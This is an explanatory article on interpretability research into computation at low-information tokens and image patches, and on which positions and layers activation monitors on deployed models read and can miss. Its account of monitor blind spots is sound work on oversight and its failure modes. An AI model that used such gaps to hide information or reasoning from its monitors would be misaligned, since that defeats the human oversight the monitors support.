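# Computation at low-information tokens in transformers, and what activation monitors can miss

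## How transformers store information by position, and how monitors read it

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks) and keeps a separate list of numbers for each one. Those numbers can contain information about the model's processing that its written output does not, and some AI companies now run software that inspects them on live traffic. Choosing which tokens to inspect is hard because researchers keep finding useful information at tokens that mean almost nothing by themselves, such as commas, line breaks, strings of dots and, in models that process images, patches of blank background.

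### One prompt, followed through the network

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) used prompts like "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is" to study how models track whether a text is favourable. One of their models was GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers. If each word and punctuation mark counts as one token, the prompt fills 16 positions, with the comma at position 7 and the final "is" at position 16.

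The model starts by looking up a vector for each token, which in GPT-2 small is a list of 768 numbers. Each position then has its own running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing. What one layer adds stays there for later layers to use unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at position 16 by an output matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and "great" might score highest.

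Most of the work inside a layer happens at each position separately. Attention is the exception, since it moves information from one position to another. An attention head (each layer has several) does this in three steps:

1. At every position $j$ it computes a value from the residual stream, $v_j = W_V x_j$.
2. For the receiving position $i$ it takes a weighted sum of those values, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$.
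3. It multiplies the sum by an output matrix, $W_O r_i$, and adds the result to the residual stream at $i$.

The head computes the weights $A_{ij}$ by comparing the query vector at position $i$ with the key vector at each position $j$. If the query at "is" matches the key at "incredible" much better than any other key, nearly all the weight goes to that position and the head mostly copies information from it.

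In a language model, a position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. The state at the comma therefore depends only on tokens 1 to 7. This lets the model compute each position's keys and values once and store them in the KV cache. To process a seventeenth token, the model computes new queries and compares them with the stored keys, without reprocessing the first sixteen tokens.

So anything the model computes at the comma can affect later text only through the KV cache, which carries information only to later positions and later layers. In layer 9, later positions read keys and values computed from the comma's residual stream at the start of that layer. A result the model computes at the comma in layer 8 can therefore reach "is" in layer 9 at the earliest.

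### Why a comma can hold as much as a noun

The comma's vector has 768 numbers, as many as the vector for "incredible", but recording that the token is a comma uses little of that capacity. Elhage and colleagues found that token embeddings (the looked-up starting vectors) mostly occupy a small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves the rest free for later layers to use. They also believe that the residual stream at a position often has some dimensions dedicated to information about other tokens.

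Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a stronger result in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. If a language model starts from random weights and learns by ordinary gradient descent, then with probability one any two different prompts produce different vectors at the last token. If the film prompt is cut off after "incredible,", the comma becomes the last token. Later tokens cannot change the comma's vector, so the result also covers the comma in the full prompt. In principle, that vector identifies every word before it.

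The proof uses the fact that the vector at the last token is a real-analytic function of the weights, which roughly means the function has no kinks or flat patches. For any two given prompts, the difference between their vectors is therefore either zero for all possible weights or zero only on a set of weights that a random draw has zero probability of hitting. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by finding one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different vectors. They also show that gradient descent does not then move the weights into that set. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two prompts with the same vector.

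The theorem does not guarantee that later layers can use the difference between two vectors, which may be too small. The recovery algorithm in the same paper needs the states at all positions in a layer, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from a single final vector to future work. The proof does not cover quantisation, which rounds a model's numbers to fewer bits. The theorem also applies equally to nouns and commas, so it gives no reason to expect a model to favour commas. It does undercut the assumption that a token that seems to carry little information must have a vector that also seems to carry little. Experiments are needed to find out what usable information a model stores there.

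### Monitors that read activations

The intermediate numbers that a network computes are its activations, and an activation monitor is a detector that reads them to flag unwanted behaviour. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe monitors for spotting requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google DeepMind drew on that work when it put such monitors into user-facing versions of its Gemini model. The simplest design they tested takes the vector $x_j$ at every token from one fixed layer near the middle of the network, multiplies each by a learned weight vector $w$, and averages:

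$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

If the score passes a threshold, the system intervenes. Since the model has already computed the vectors, the monitor adds only a little arithmetic. The best designs performed about as well as a full language model given the same request, with less than a ten-thousandth of the computation. But designs that worked on short prompts often did badly on long ones.

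A text monitor, by contrast, reads only the model's input and output. A chain-of-thought monitor is a text monitor that also reads the reasoning a model writes before its answer. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) defines the chain-of-thought monitor as observing the prompt and the written reasoning, $(X, Z_T)$, and the activation monitor as observing those plus the internal computation, $(X, Z_T, Z_L)$. Under these definitions, a perfect activation monitor can never do worse, because it has all the information the chain-of-thought monitor has. But real activation monitors usually see only a small part of $Z_L$, and that part can easily contain less information about a model's behaviour than the transcript does.

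It is also unclear how much the internal computation adds when the transcript is informative. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to predict whether a hint or an injected instruction had changed a model's answer. Some monitors read activations from the original run. Others read activations from the same model processing an altered copy of the transcript, with the wording paraphrased, the chat formatting changed or a system prompt added. The researchers compared the monitors by AUROC, the chance that a monitor scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The original activations gave the highest AUROC in every setting, but by at most 0.014 over the best altered version.

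That margin is small, which should temper claims that activations offer a unique view of what a model is doing. But the altered copies still contained the hint or injection and the model's answer, so most of the evidence was available on a second reading. We can infer little from this result about cases where the visible tokens carry no evidence. Oldfield and colleagues also checked that their monitors could detect something absent from the text. They either added or subtracted a random vector in the residual stream at the answer token, and the monitors learned to tell which.

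Those monitors could draw on the whole KV cache because each was a small add-on to the model itself that answered a follow-up question about the conversation. With a low-compute probe, someone has to specify which activations it reads. *Undercurrent*, an open-source library for running monitors on live models (Khatri, 2026), requires the operator to specify a layer, a type of activation and a position. The first example in its documentation uses GPT-2 and reads the residual stream at layer 6 at the last token of the prompt. For the film review, that would be one vector out of 192 (16 positions times 12 layers).

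When a monitor can interrupt the model, the delay it adds grows with the number of layer and position pairs it reads. Finding the right pairs to read also takes a lot of work. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model Internals Speak Volumes* that an exhaustive search means training a separate detector for every combination of layer and position, and that a poor guess can make information look absent when it is present elsewhere. Many people choose a position out of habit. The experiments in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) read the answer token by default. Others average over tokens or take the highest score, and each of these rules can miss different information.

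A monitor that reads only the last token, "is", at layer 6 may still get the information stored at the comma if attention has already copied it there. If the copying happens in layer 9, the layer-6 vector at "is" will not contain that information, and the monitor would have needed to read a later layer or the comma itself.

### The tools

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from an activation. A **linear probe** takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries and converts it into a probability. For example, if a probe predicts whether a review is favourable, an activation of $(2, -1, 0.5)$ and learned weights of $(1, 0, 2)$ give a sum of 3, which corresponds to a probability of about 95 percent that it is. Tigges and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations at adjectives such as "incredible" and "horrible". The learned weights define a direction in the space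 of activations, with positive sentiment towards one end and negative towards the other.

The **logit lens** takes a vector from the middle of the network and passes it through the output layer as if it came from the final layer, which requires no training. If the vector at "is" after layer 8 gives "great" as the top word, the prediction had largely formed by layer 8. The method tends to work in late layers and to give gibberish in early ones, where the activations are not yet in a form the output layer can decode.

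**Jacobian lens.** This lens tries to repair that problem by first estimating what an activation usually leads to. Suppose that raising one entry of a layer-5 vector by 0.1 raises the final score for "great" by 0.3, on average over many texts. Ignoring some rescaling, the lens then multiplies that entry by 3 when it scores "great". In full, as *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) sets it out, the lens averages the derivative of final-layer states with respect to the activation, over texts and over the current and all later positions:

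$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\quad t' \ge t$$

The lens multiplies the activation by $J_\ell$, then applies the output layer. Because $J_\ell$ includes effects on later positions, the lens can connect a comma with words that appear well after it. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) notes that, because $J_\ell$ is an average, the top words reflect what such an activation tends to produce across contexts, which may not be what it produces in this one.

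**Ablation** changes activations, whereas probes and lenses only read them. It overwrites an activation with zeros, or with its average over many texts, and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. If zeroing the comma's vector makes "great" less likely, the prediction depended on something in that vector, which could be the reviewer's opinion or the fact that a clause had ended. Tigges and colleagues narrowed this down by removing only the part of the vector that lies along the sentiment direction.

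**Activation patching** replaces an activation in one run of a model with one from another run of the same model. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Researchers save the model's activations on the Louvre prompt, then run it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrite one activation with the saved one. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that activation carried information about the landmark. The language and sentence form are the same in both prompts, so they cannot explain the shift.

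The direction of copying determines what a patch tests. Copying an activation from an altered prompt into a normal run tests whether the original activation was necessary, while copying from a normal run into an altered one tests whether the activation is enough to restore the normal answer. If GPT-2 can pick up the reviewer's opinion from either the comma or "incredible", corrupting only the comma will change nothing, even though the comma alone would have been enough. Networks also contain backup components that take over when the usual ones fail, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup compensated for about 70 percent of the loss. For both reasons, a failed patch at one position is weaker evidence than a successful one.

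### Three questions for every case

For any token position, it helps to ask:

1. Is the information decodable there? That is, can a probe or a lens recover it from the activation?
2. Is it causally used there? That is, does changing it at that position change the output accordingly?
3. Would a given monitor read that position?

A probe can find information at a position even when the model doesn't use it from there. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave models the first line of a rhyming couplet, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," followed by a line break, and let them write the second line. In the largest models they tested from three families (Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3), a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme word. They then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, at the most effective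 layer, 63 percent of the second lines switched to the other poem's rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, almost none did at any layer, because those models still took the rhyme from the word "fright."

Ma and Rui suggest that the line break may hold a readable but unused copy of the rhyme word's sound simply because it attends to that word. Patching one layer at a time doesn't fully rule out that the model uses the copy. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reports a stronger test on a smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, which replaced the line break's state at every layer at once. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch, a difference well within chance.

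A monitor set to the last prompt token would read the line break in all of Ma and Rui's prompts, but only because those prompts end there. If the same couplet appeared in the middle of a longer prompt, the monitor would read some other token. A monitor can still use a copy of information that the model does not need, because it only requires a signal that correlates with the behaviour. Relying on such a copy is risky, however, because further training could remove it without changing the behaviour.

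Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, put meaningless dots between a question and the word "Answer:", and found that two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, solved more problems with the dots than without. The logit lens could read intermediate results at the dots. To test whether the model used this information, Brauer and colleagues took questions of the form "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" and replaced the KV cache at the dots with the cache from a question about a different fact. The other question's answer rose from about 96th to about 11th in DeepSeek V3's ranking of possible outputs, which showed that the model was using the information at the dots. A text monitor would have seen only a row of dots, and a probe on the last prompt token would have read the activations at the colon after "Answer".

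## Blank image patches that store information about the whole picture

The idea that transformers reuse near-empty tokens dates to 2023 and began with image models. A vision transformer cuts a picture into small squares, or patches, and gives each one a token position. A 224-by-224-pixel picture cut into 14-by-14-pixel patches fills 256 positions. Before the first layer, the model adds a position vector to each patch to encode its place in the grid. The layers then work much as they do in GPT-2, except that every patch can attend to every other. Most of these models also have a class token, an extra position that matches no part of the picture. Its final vector serves as a summary of the whole image.

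### Patches with unusually long vectors

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) tried to explain why LOST, a program that finds objects in photographs by comparing patch vectors with one another, did poorly with the model DINOv2. LOST had worked well with DINOv2's predecessor, DINO, which learns from images without labels, and DINOv2 was very good at other tasks that depend on patch vectors, such as estimating depth.

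Darcet and colleagues measured the length, or norm, of each patch's output vector in the largest DINOv2 model, which has 40 layers. Most norms were below 100, but 2.37 percent of patches had norms above 150, or about six in a picture of 256 patches. These outliers separated from the other patches around layer 15. They appeared only after a third of training was complete, and only in the three largest of the six model sizes tested.

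The outliers were mostly patches of plain background. Before the first layer, an outlier patch was usually very similar to its four neighbours. A model loses little information by overwriting one patch of blue sky if the patches around it show the same thing.

To find out what the outliers contained instead, Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on single patch vectors:

| What the probe had to recover | Ordinary patch | Outlier patch |
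|---|---|---|
| The patch's position in the grid (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| The patch's own pixels (error, lower is better) | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| The type of aircraft in the picture (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| The model of car in the picture (accuracy) | 10.8% | 85.2% |
| The picture's ImageNet category (accuracy) | 65.8% | 69.0% |

The model had added position information to every patch at the start, so the probe's poor accuracy at recovering it suggests that later layers discarded it. The aircraft result suggests that other information replaced it. A patch of empty sky contains no evidence about which aircraft is in the picture, so the probe must be using information that attention brought in from other patches. But the gap depends heavily on the task. On ImageNet, a broad set of 1,000 categories, it was only about three points.

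Darcet and colleagues proposed that large models learn to recognise redundant patches and use them to store, process and retrieve global information. The probes support the claim about storage, because global information can be decoded from the outliers, but they don't show whether later layers retrieve it.

### Registers, and why LOST had been failing

The researchers retrained the models with a few extra tokens, which they named registers, to give the models somewhere else to store this information. Each register starts from the same learned vector for every picture and takes part in attention like any patch, and the model discards it after the last layer. Four registers add less than 2 percent to the computation.

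With registers, the outlier patches disappeared from DINOv2, from OpenCLIP, which learns from captioned images, and from DeiT-III, which learns from category labels. The registers seem to have taken over the role of storing information about the whole image. In a DINOv2 model without registers, a probe on an outlier patch identified aircraft with 73.3 percent accuracy. After retraining with one register, a probe on the register reached 71.1 percent. Probes on ordinary patches stayed near 15 percent in both models.

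Adding registers to DINOv2 raised the share of pictures in which LOST correctly located an object from 35.3 to 55.4 percent on VOC 2007, a standard set of photographs. The original DINO still scored higher, at 61.9 percent, so outliers were not the whole problem. With OpenCLIP, registers lowered the score slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1 percent.

LOST links patches whose vectors correlate, then starts from the patch with the fewest links and grows a region around it. Every step depends on a patch's vector describing what is at that patch's location. In DINOv2 this was false for about one patch in forty, which was enough to spoil the results. DINOv2's strong scores on other benchmarks did not reveal the problem. Designers of an activation monitor make a similar assumption if they choose which positions to monitor by what the tokens there mean.

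### The neurons that create outliers

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the outliers to a small number of neurons in the part of each layer that processes each position separately. An active neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream at that position, scaled by how active it is. In a 12-layer OpenCLIP model, outliers appeared just after this part of layer 6, where fewer than 10 neurons were consistently very active at outlier patches. In a 24-layer DINOv2 model, they appeared at layer 17, with fewer than 25 such neurons.

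To test whether these neurons cause the outliers, Jiang and colleagues tried to move them:

1. Over many pictures, they averaged each neuron's activation at the outlier positions and kept the neurons with the highest averages.
2. On a new picture, they took each of these neurons' highest activation and copied it to a position of their choice.
3. They set the neuron to zero at every other position.

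The outlier then appeared at the chosen position, and the same method could arrange outliers in the shape of a heart. Applying it to random neurons had little effect, even at equally high activations.

They then appended a blank token, a vector of zeros, and moved the outliers there, which gave an existing model a working register without retraining. LOST's score on VOC 2007 rose from 32.2 to 53.8, close to the 56.2 it reached with a DINOv2 model trained with registers. On ImageNet, a probe on the added token and a probe on an outlier patch in the unedited model both reached 84.5 percent, compared with 73.3 percent for a probe on a patch from the centre of the picture.

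Another experiment gives better evidence than the position probe that a patch loses its local content when it becomes an outlier. CLIP, the OpenAI model that OpenCLIP reproduces, often misclassifies an object if someone writes the name of a different object on it. These attacks succeeded 50.5 percent of the time. When Jiang and colleagues moved the outliers onto the patches with the writing, the rate fell to 7.5 percent, about the same as when they painted over the text.

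### Whether the model uses what the outliers store

Jiang and colleagues also switched the neurons off without moving the outliers elsewhere, and OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy fell from 71.3 to 55.6 percent. On its own, this drop would look like good evidence that the model had been retrieving global information from the outliers.

But they found that a constant could restore all the lost accuracy. They recorded the keys and values that each attention head computed from the added token, averaged them over 1,000 pictures, and gave the head those averages on every new picture. Accuracy returned to 71.3 percent. The averages contain nothing specific to the new picture, so this model didn't need the outliers' picture-specific content for this task. That content may have been decodable but unused, like the rhyme word at the line break in Qwen3.

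Results from OpenCLIP may not apply to DINOv2. Darcet and colleagues noticed that OpenCLIP's outliers show up clearly in the keys and queries but hardly at all in the values, which are the part that attention copies. If the values filter out the outliers, later positions could not get much information from them.

There is contrary evidence for large DINOv2 models, though it concerns registers. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, restricted the last attention layer so that the class token could read only from patches, or only from registers. They then checked whether the model's output still placed the same pictures close together. In the two smaller models, reading only from patches gave almost the same result as reading from everything. In the largest model, with 1.1 billion parameters, reading only from registers matched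 the unrestricted output better than reading only from patches did. If the registers held a constant, every picture would get the same output, so the registers in that model supply picture-specific information that the last layer uses. Nobody has shown the same for the outlier patches of a model without registers.

Lappe and Giese also explain why earlier researchers had concluded that high-norm tokens contain nothing specific to the picture. In the largest model, the longest register vectors from different pictures have an average cosine similarity of 0.9989, where 1 means exactly the same direction. A few enormous entries dominate that comparison. The model shrinks those entries when it rescales each vector before attention, and the smaller entries can still differ from picture to picture. A monitor that compared the raw vectors could easily miss these differences.

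### Other models and other architectures

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 2023 experiments and extended them to more models. It confirmed the main results for the largest DINOv2 model, where a probe recovered a patch's position 45.5 percent of the time from ordinary patches and 7.6 percent from outliers. But size mattered less than Darcet and colleagues had thought. Fairly small versions of OpenCLIP and DeiT-III also had outliers, and these were about ten points better than ordinary patches for identifying the picture's category.

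The pattern changes in some newer designs that shrink the grid of patches as the image passes through the network, or limit attention to small windows. In one of them, PVT, a probe recovered the position of high-norm patches with 100 percent accuracy, and those patches were worse than ordinary ones for classification. This is the reverse of DINOv2, so a high norm does not by itself indicate that a patch stores information about the whole image.

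Background patches without long vectors can also store information about the whole picture. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, found the patch most similar to the class token in each picture and checked whether it lay on the main object. It did in 42.7 percent of pictures for a standard vision transformer, 41.5 percent for one with registers, which removed the long vectors, and 45.3 percent for the original DINO, which has none. Shi and colleagues argue that models spread information about the object into the background from the start of training, because the background has so many patches and attention can reach all of them. When they confined attention to small windows in every layer of a smaller model, the figure rose from 50.1 to 59.8 percent, but classification accuracy dropped from 72.3 to 63.9 percent.

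How strongly a background patch's representation reflects nearby objects also depends on the layer. *Object Context Leaves a Halo* (2026) describes an experiment that kept a background patch the same and changed what surrounded it. In DINOv2 with registers, the representations of patches within about 16 pixels of an object changed 8 to 20 percent more than those of distant patches. The effect peaked in the middle layers and faded towards the output, so reading only the final layer would mostly miss it.

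It is also hard to predict which blank patch will become an outlier. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) cropped the same picture twice for CLIP, shifting the second crop by one patch, and compared the region both crops shared. The pixels there were identical, but in the smallest model they tested, attention on outliers moved by an average of 5.4 patches, compared with 2.5 for attention on other patches. A position rule based on the outliers in one crop would therefore often be wrong for the next.

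### A conflicting result from a small model

Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, take a different view, suggesting that outliers are a "texture sink" and that registers hold the higher-level meaning. They based this on sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. They trained one on registers and another on the outlier patches of a DINOv2 model without registers. For each picture, they deleted the five most active features and measured how much the final patch vectors changed. Deleting register features reduced the similarity to the original vectors by 48.17 percent, compared with 0.31 percent for outlier features. The outlier features also seemed to represent texture and background.

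This would undercut the 2023 account if it held for large models, but Varma and colleagues studied layer 8 of DINOv2-small, and Darcet and colleagues saw no outliers in models of that size. Varma and colleagues counted the 2.37 percent of patches with the largest norms as outliers, a procedure that finds outliers in any model. Baxevanakis and colleagues had already examined the top 2 percent in DINOv2-small. A probe on those patches identified the picture's category 57.0 percent of the time, against 55.6 percent for the rest, and the patches did not tend to sit in redundant regions. They seem to be ordinary patches with slightly larger norms. Baxevanakis and colleagues measured norms at the output, so layer 8 could still have real outliers, but the 0.31 percent figure seems unlikely to describe the same phenomenon.

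The 48.17 percent figure has problems too. Deleting the five least active register features reduced similarity by almost as much, 47.05 percent, so the result depends very little on which features are deleted. Varma and colleagues acknowledge this, and conclude that the model breaks down once it loses enough registers, whatever they contained. When they replaced one register with its average, almost nothing changed, but replacing a second caused an abrupt drop of about half. Part of the damage may also come from the autoencoder, whose reconstructions of register vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.63 to the originals. Every condition they report deletes some features, so the results don't show how much damage this reconstruction error causes on its own.

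The two figures also come from different models, so they aren't directly comparable. This kind of deletion has little effect anywhere on the model without registers. Deleting the top five features from an autoencoder trained on all of that model's tokens reduced similarity by just 0.65 percent.

The texture labels come partly from a language model that captioned the image patches where each feature was most active. Like LOST, this method relies on the assumption that a patch's vector describes the patch. An outlier on a blank wall would get a caption about a blank wall even if its vector identified the aircraft in front of it. A second check mapped the activations themselves into CLIP's representation space, and the results matched the captions, so the labels may still be right for this model.

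Other researchers have reached different conclusions about what registers contain. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) reports that the DINOv2 features active only on registers respond to lighting, motion blur and artistic style, and do not correspond to objects. In *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026) trained a network to redraw pictures from four registers alone. The network recovered some of the colour and texture but lost much of the object detail. Both results are consistent with registers describing the whole scene, but they fit poorly with the claim that outliers store texture and registers store meaning.

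Varma and colleagues plan to repeat their analysis on larger models, including DINOv2-large. They have already trained autoencoders at layers 4, 8 and 11 of that model, but Jiang and colleagues found that its outliers first appear at layer 17.

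## Attention sinks that do nothing and attention sinks that broadcast

Outlier patches tend to attract far more attention than other patches, and some tokens in language models similarly attract far more attention than others. In many cases, most of the sequence attends to such a token because it contains almost no information.

### Why attention has to go somewhere

An attention head converts its matching scores into weights with the softmax function,

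$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $q_i$ is the query at position $i$, $k_j$ is the key at position $j$, and $d$ is the number of entries in each. The weights add up to 1, so a head has to read something even when nothing in the text is relevant to it. If a head compares a query with ten keys and every score (the exponent above) is 0, each position gets a weight of 0.1, and the head adds an average of ten irrelevant values to the residual stream. Now suppose one of the ten scores 5. It gets $e^5/(e^5+9)$, or 94 percent of the weight, and if its value vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing.

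Xiao and colleagues identified this pattern in language models in 2023 and called such positions attention sinks. According to *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026), they attributed it to softmax and suggested that early tokens collect the spare attention because every later position can attend to them. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 papers, notes that in LLaMA and other widely used models the first token often gets the most attention in 98 percent of heads. The first token can be a sink even if it isn't a special start-of-text token. In tests of Llama-2-7B without that token, reported in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026), the first position still scored 0.93 out of 1 on a measure of sink behaviour, compared with less than 0.01 at positions 15 to 17.

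The other common sinks in the survey are delimiters, words with little meaning, and background patches. Models may learn to use these as sinks because nearly every input contains them and overwriting them loses little information.

In 2024, Sun and colleagues connected sinks with massive activations, a handful of entries in the residual stream that are enormously larger than the rest. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces how one leads to the other:

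1. In a few early layers, the component that processes each position separately strongly amplifies vectors that point in one particular direction. Tokens that line up with it acquire huge entries, which persist through the middle layers.
2. Before attention, the model rescales each vector. The huge entries dominate the result, so the vectors of quite different tokens come out nearly identical.
3. Their keys are then nearly identical too, and a head whose queries match that key gives these tokens most of its attention on any input.

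A token can have a huge residual-stream vector but a tiny value vector. In *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured both in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The first and eleventh tokens, which were sinks, had much longer residual-stream vectors than other tokens but much shorter key and value vectors. OpenCLIP's outlier patches look similar, since they hardly show up in the values.

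### Sinks that do nothing

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* that two different computations produce the same attention pattern. They call the first an adaptive NOP, after the "no operation" instruction in assembly language. A head that has nothing to add for some position sends that position's attention to a sink with a near-zero value vector. The NOP is adaptive because the same head can do useful work for other positions.

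In principle, a head could also output nothing by reading a large value that the other values happen to cancel. Fesser and colleagues proved a bound that limits this. Suppose each position in some group gives the sink at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention, and the head's output at each of them has length at most $\delta$. If $V$ is the length of the longest value vector in the head, then the sink's value $v_s$ satisfies

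$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V}{1-\epsilon}$$

This holds because the sink contributes a vector of length at least $(1-\epsilon)\|v_s\|$, and everything else together contributes at most $\epsilon V$. The rest can therefore cancel at most $\epsilon V$ of the sink's contribution, and what remains can't exceed $\delta$.

With $\epsilon = 0.05$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $V = 5.5$, the bound is $(0.1 + 0.275)/0.95$, or about 0.39, which is 7 percent of the length of the longest value vector. The bound weakens quickly as attention spreads out. At $\epsilon = 0.5$ it is 5.7, which is uninformative because no value vector in the head is that long.

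To test whether training finds this solution, Fesser and colleagues trained a single attention head on sequences of 32 random vectors. At some positions the correct output was the unchanged input, so the head had to add nothing, while at the rest it was zero, so the head had to cancel the input. Each sequence also included a spare token with no role in the task. After training, the spare token received 99.3 percent of the attention from positions where the head had to add nothing, and 1.2 percent from the others. The spare token's value vector had length 0.063, compared with 7.87 for an ordinary token.

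Setting that value to exactly zero left the error at 0.019. Replacing it with an ordinary token's value raised the error to 0.50, and blocking attention to the spare token raised it to 0.14. So the model did attend to the spare token, and would have passed on whatever value the token held.

### Sinks that broadcast

A broadcast sink has a value of normal length, and every position that reads it receives roughly the same vector. If the value is $(2, -1)$ and two positions give it weights of 0.90 and 0.95, they receive $(1.8, -0.9)$ and $(1.9, -0.95)$. Stack these outputs as the rows of a matrix and every row is a multiple of $v_s$, which makes the matrix rank one:

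$$O \approx a_s v_s^\top$$

Here $a_s$ lists the weight that each position gives the sink. Real heads also give a little weight to other positions, so Fesser and colleagues use the stable rank, which is the sum of the matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest of them. It equals 1 when the rows are multiples of one vector and rises as the rows diverge. They classify a sink as broadcasting if its value vector has normal length and the stable rank is close to 1.

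The second toy task required broadcasting. In each sequence, a two-layer model had to find the vector that pointed furthest in a fixed direction and add a rotated copy of it to every position. The trained layers put 93 and 97 percent of their attention on this source. Erasing the source's value in the first layer raised the error from 0.05 to 4.37, and erasing it in the second raised the error to 3.07.

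The model needed the first layer's sink, but the content it broadcast came from the source's value in the second layer, although attention and ablation alone make the first layer look like the more important broadcaster. Fesser and colleagues showed this by replacing the source's value with one from another sequence and checking how close the output came to what that other source should have produced. Patching the second layer reduced the error against this new target from 1.91 to 0.23, while patching the first reduced it only to 1.87.

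### Both kinds in one image model

Fesser and colleagues then measured the sinks in DINOv2-G, the largest DINOv2 model, and found two clusters. Sinks in the early and middle layers mostly had values less than a fifth of the normal length, as the do-nothing account predicts. Sinks in deeper layers had stable ranks near 1 and values of normal length. The class token is the main sink in early layers, and patches are the main sinks in later ones.

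They also intervened on both kinds in trained vision transformers and measured how much the final patch vectors changed:

- **Do-nothing sinks.** Zeroing the value, or replacing it with a sink value from another picture, changed little. Inserting an ordinary value or blocking attention to the sink was much more disruptive.
- **Broadcast sinks.** Zeroing the value or blocking attention changed the patch vectors substantially. Replacing the value with the same head's average sink value, or with one from another picture, had much less effect than inserting an ordinary value.

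The last result matters most for whether these tokens store information about the picture. If a sink value from another picture works nearly as well, most of what the sink broadcasts in these heads is the same for every picture. Jiang and colleagues' success with constant keys and values in OpenCLIP also supports this conclusion, but Lappe and Giese found evidence of picture-specific registers in DINOv2, so it may not apply to every head.

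### Gating and registers move the computation around

If heads use sinks to do nothing, giving them another way to do nothing should make those sinks unnecessary. Gating provides one by multiplying each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the receiving position's vector. When these numbers are near 0, the output is close to zero regardless of where the head attends.

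Fesser and colleagues also built an alternative to broadcasting. In each layer, a separate pathway pools all positions into one vector and adds that vector back to every position, so no token has to act as the source. They added a training penalty on the part of attention's output that all positions share, to push broadcasting into the new pathway. They then trained four vision transformers and counted sinks across 368 heads:

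| Model | Do-nothing sinks per picture | Broadcast sinks per picture | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.25 | 0.09 | 60.2% |
| Gating | 0.00 | 3.80 | 61.0% |
| Pathway and penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 54.9% |
| Gating, pathway and penalty | 0.03 | 0.53 | 60.6% |

Gating seems to have removed the do-nothing sinks and multiplied the broadcast sinks by about forty, but the evidence for the removal is weak. The table counts a sink whenever 90 percent of positions give at least half their attention to the same token. If every position has to do so, the standard model has at most 0.02 do-nothing sinks per picture, so there was hardly anything to remove. Broadcast sinks still increase under the stricter rule, from 0.02 to 1.56 per picture. Each row is a single training run, and the two models with the pathway also started from a different setting for the scale of each layer's output.

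It isn't obvious why gating should encourage broadcasting. One possibility is that a head can send the same vector to every position without causing harm once each position can turn down what it receives.

Registers instead moved the computation to new positions. In a version of DINOv2-G trained with four registers, they took over nearly all the attention that had gone to patch and class-token sinks. The new sinks split into the same two clusters, with most doing nothing and a smaller group broadcasting.

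The pooled vector has no position of its own, so a monitor that reads token positions can't read it at the source. On the broadcast toy task, blocking attention in the second layer of the penalised model didn't change the error, while removing the pathway there raised it from 0.36 to 1.65. A probe could still detect the vector at any position that receives it. But a monitor that first subtracts the average across positions, to isolate what differs between tokens, would completely remove a vector that is identical at every position.

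### Chat-template tokens in an image generator

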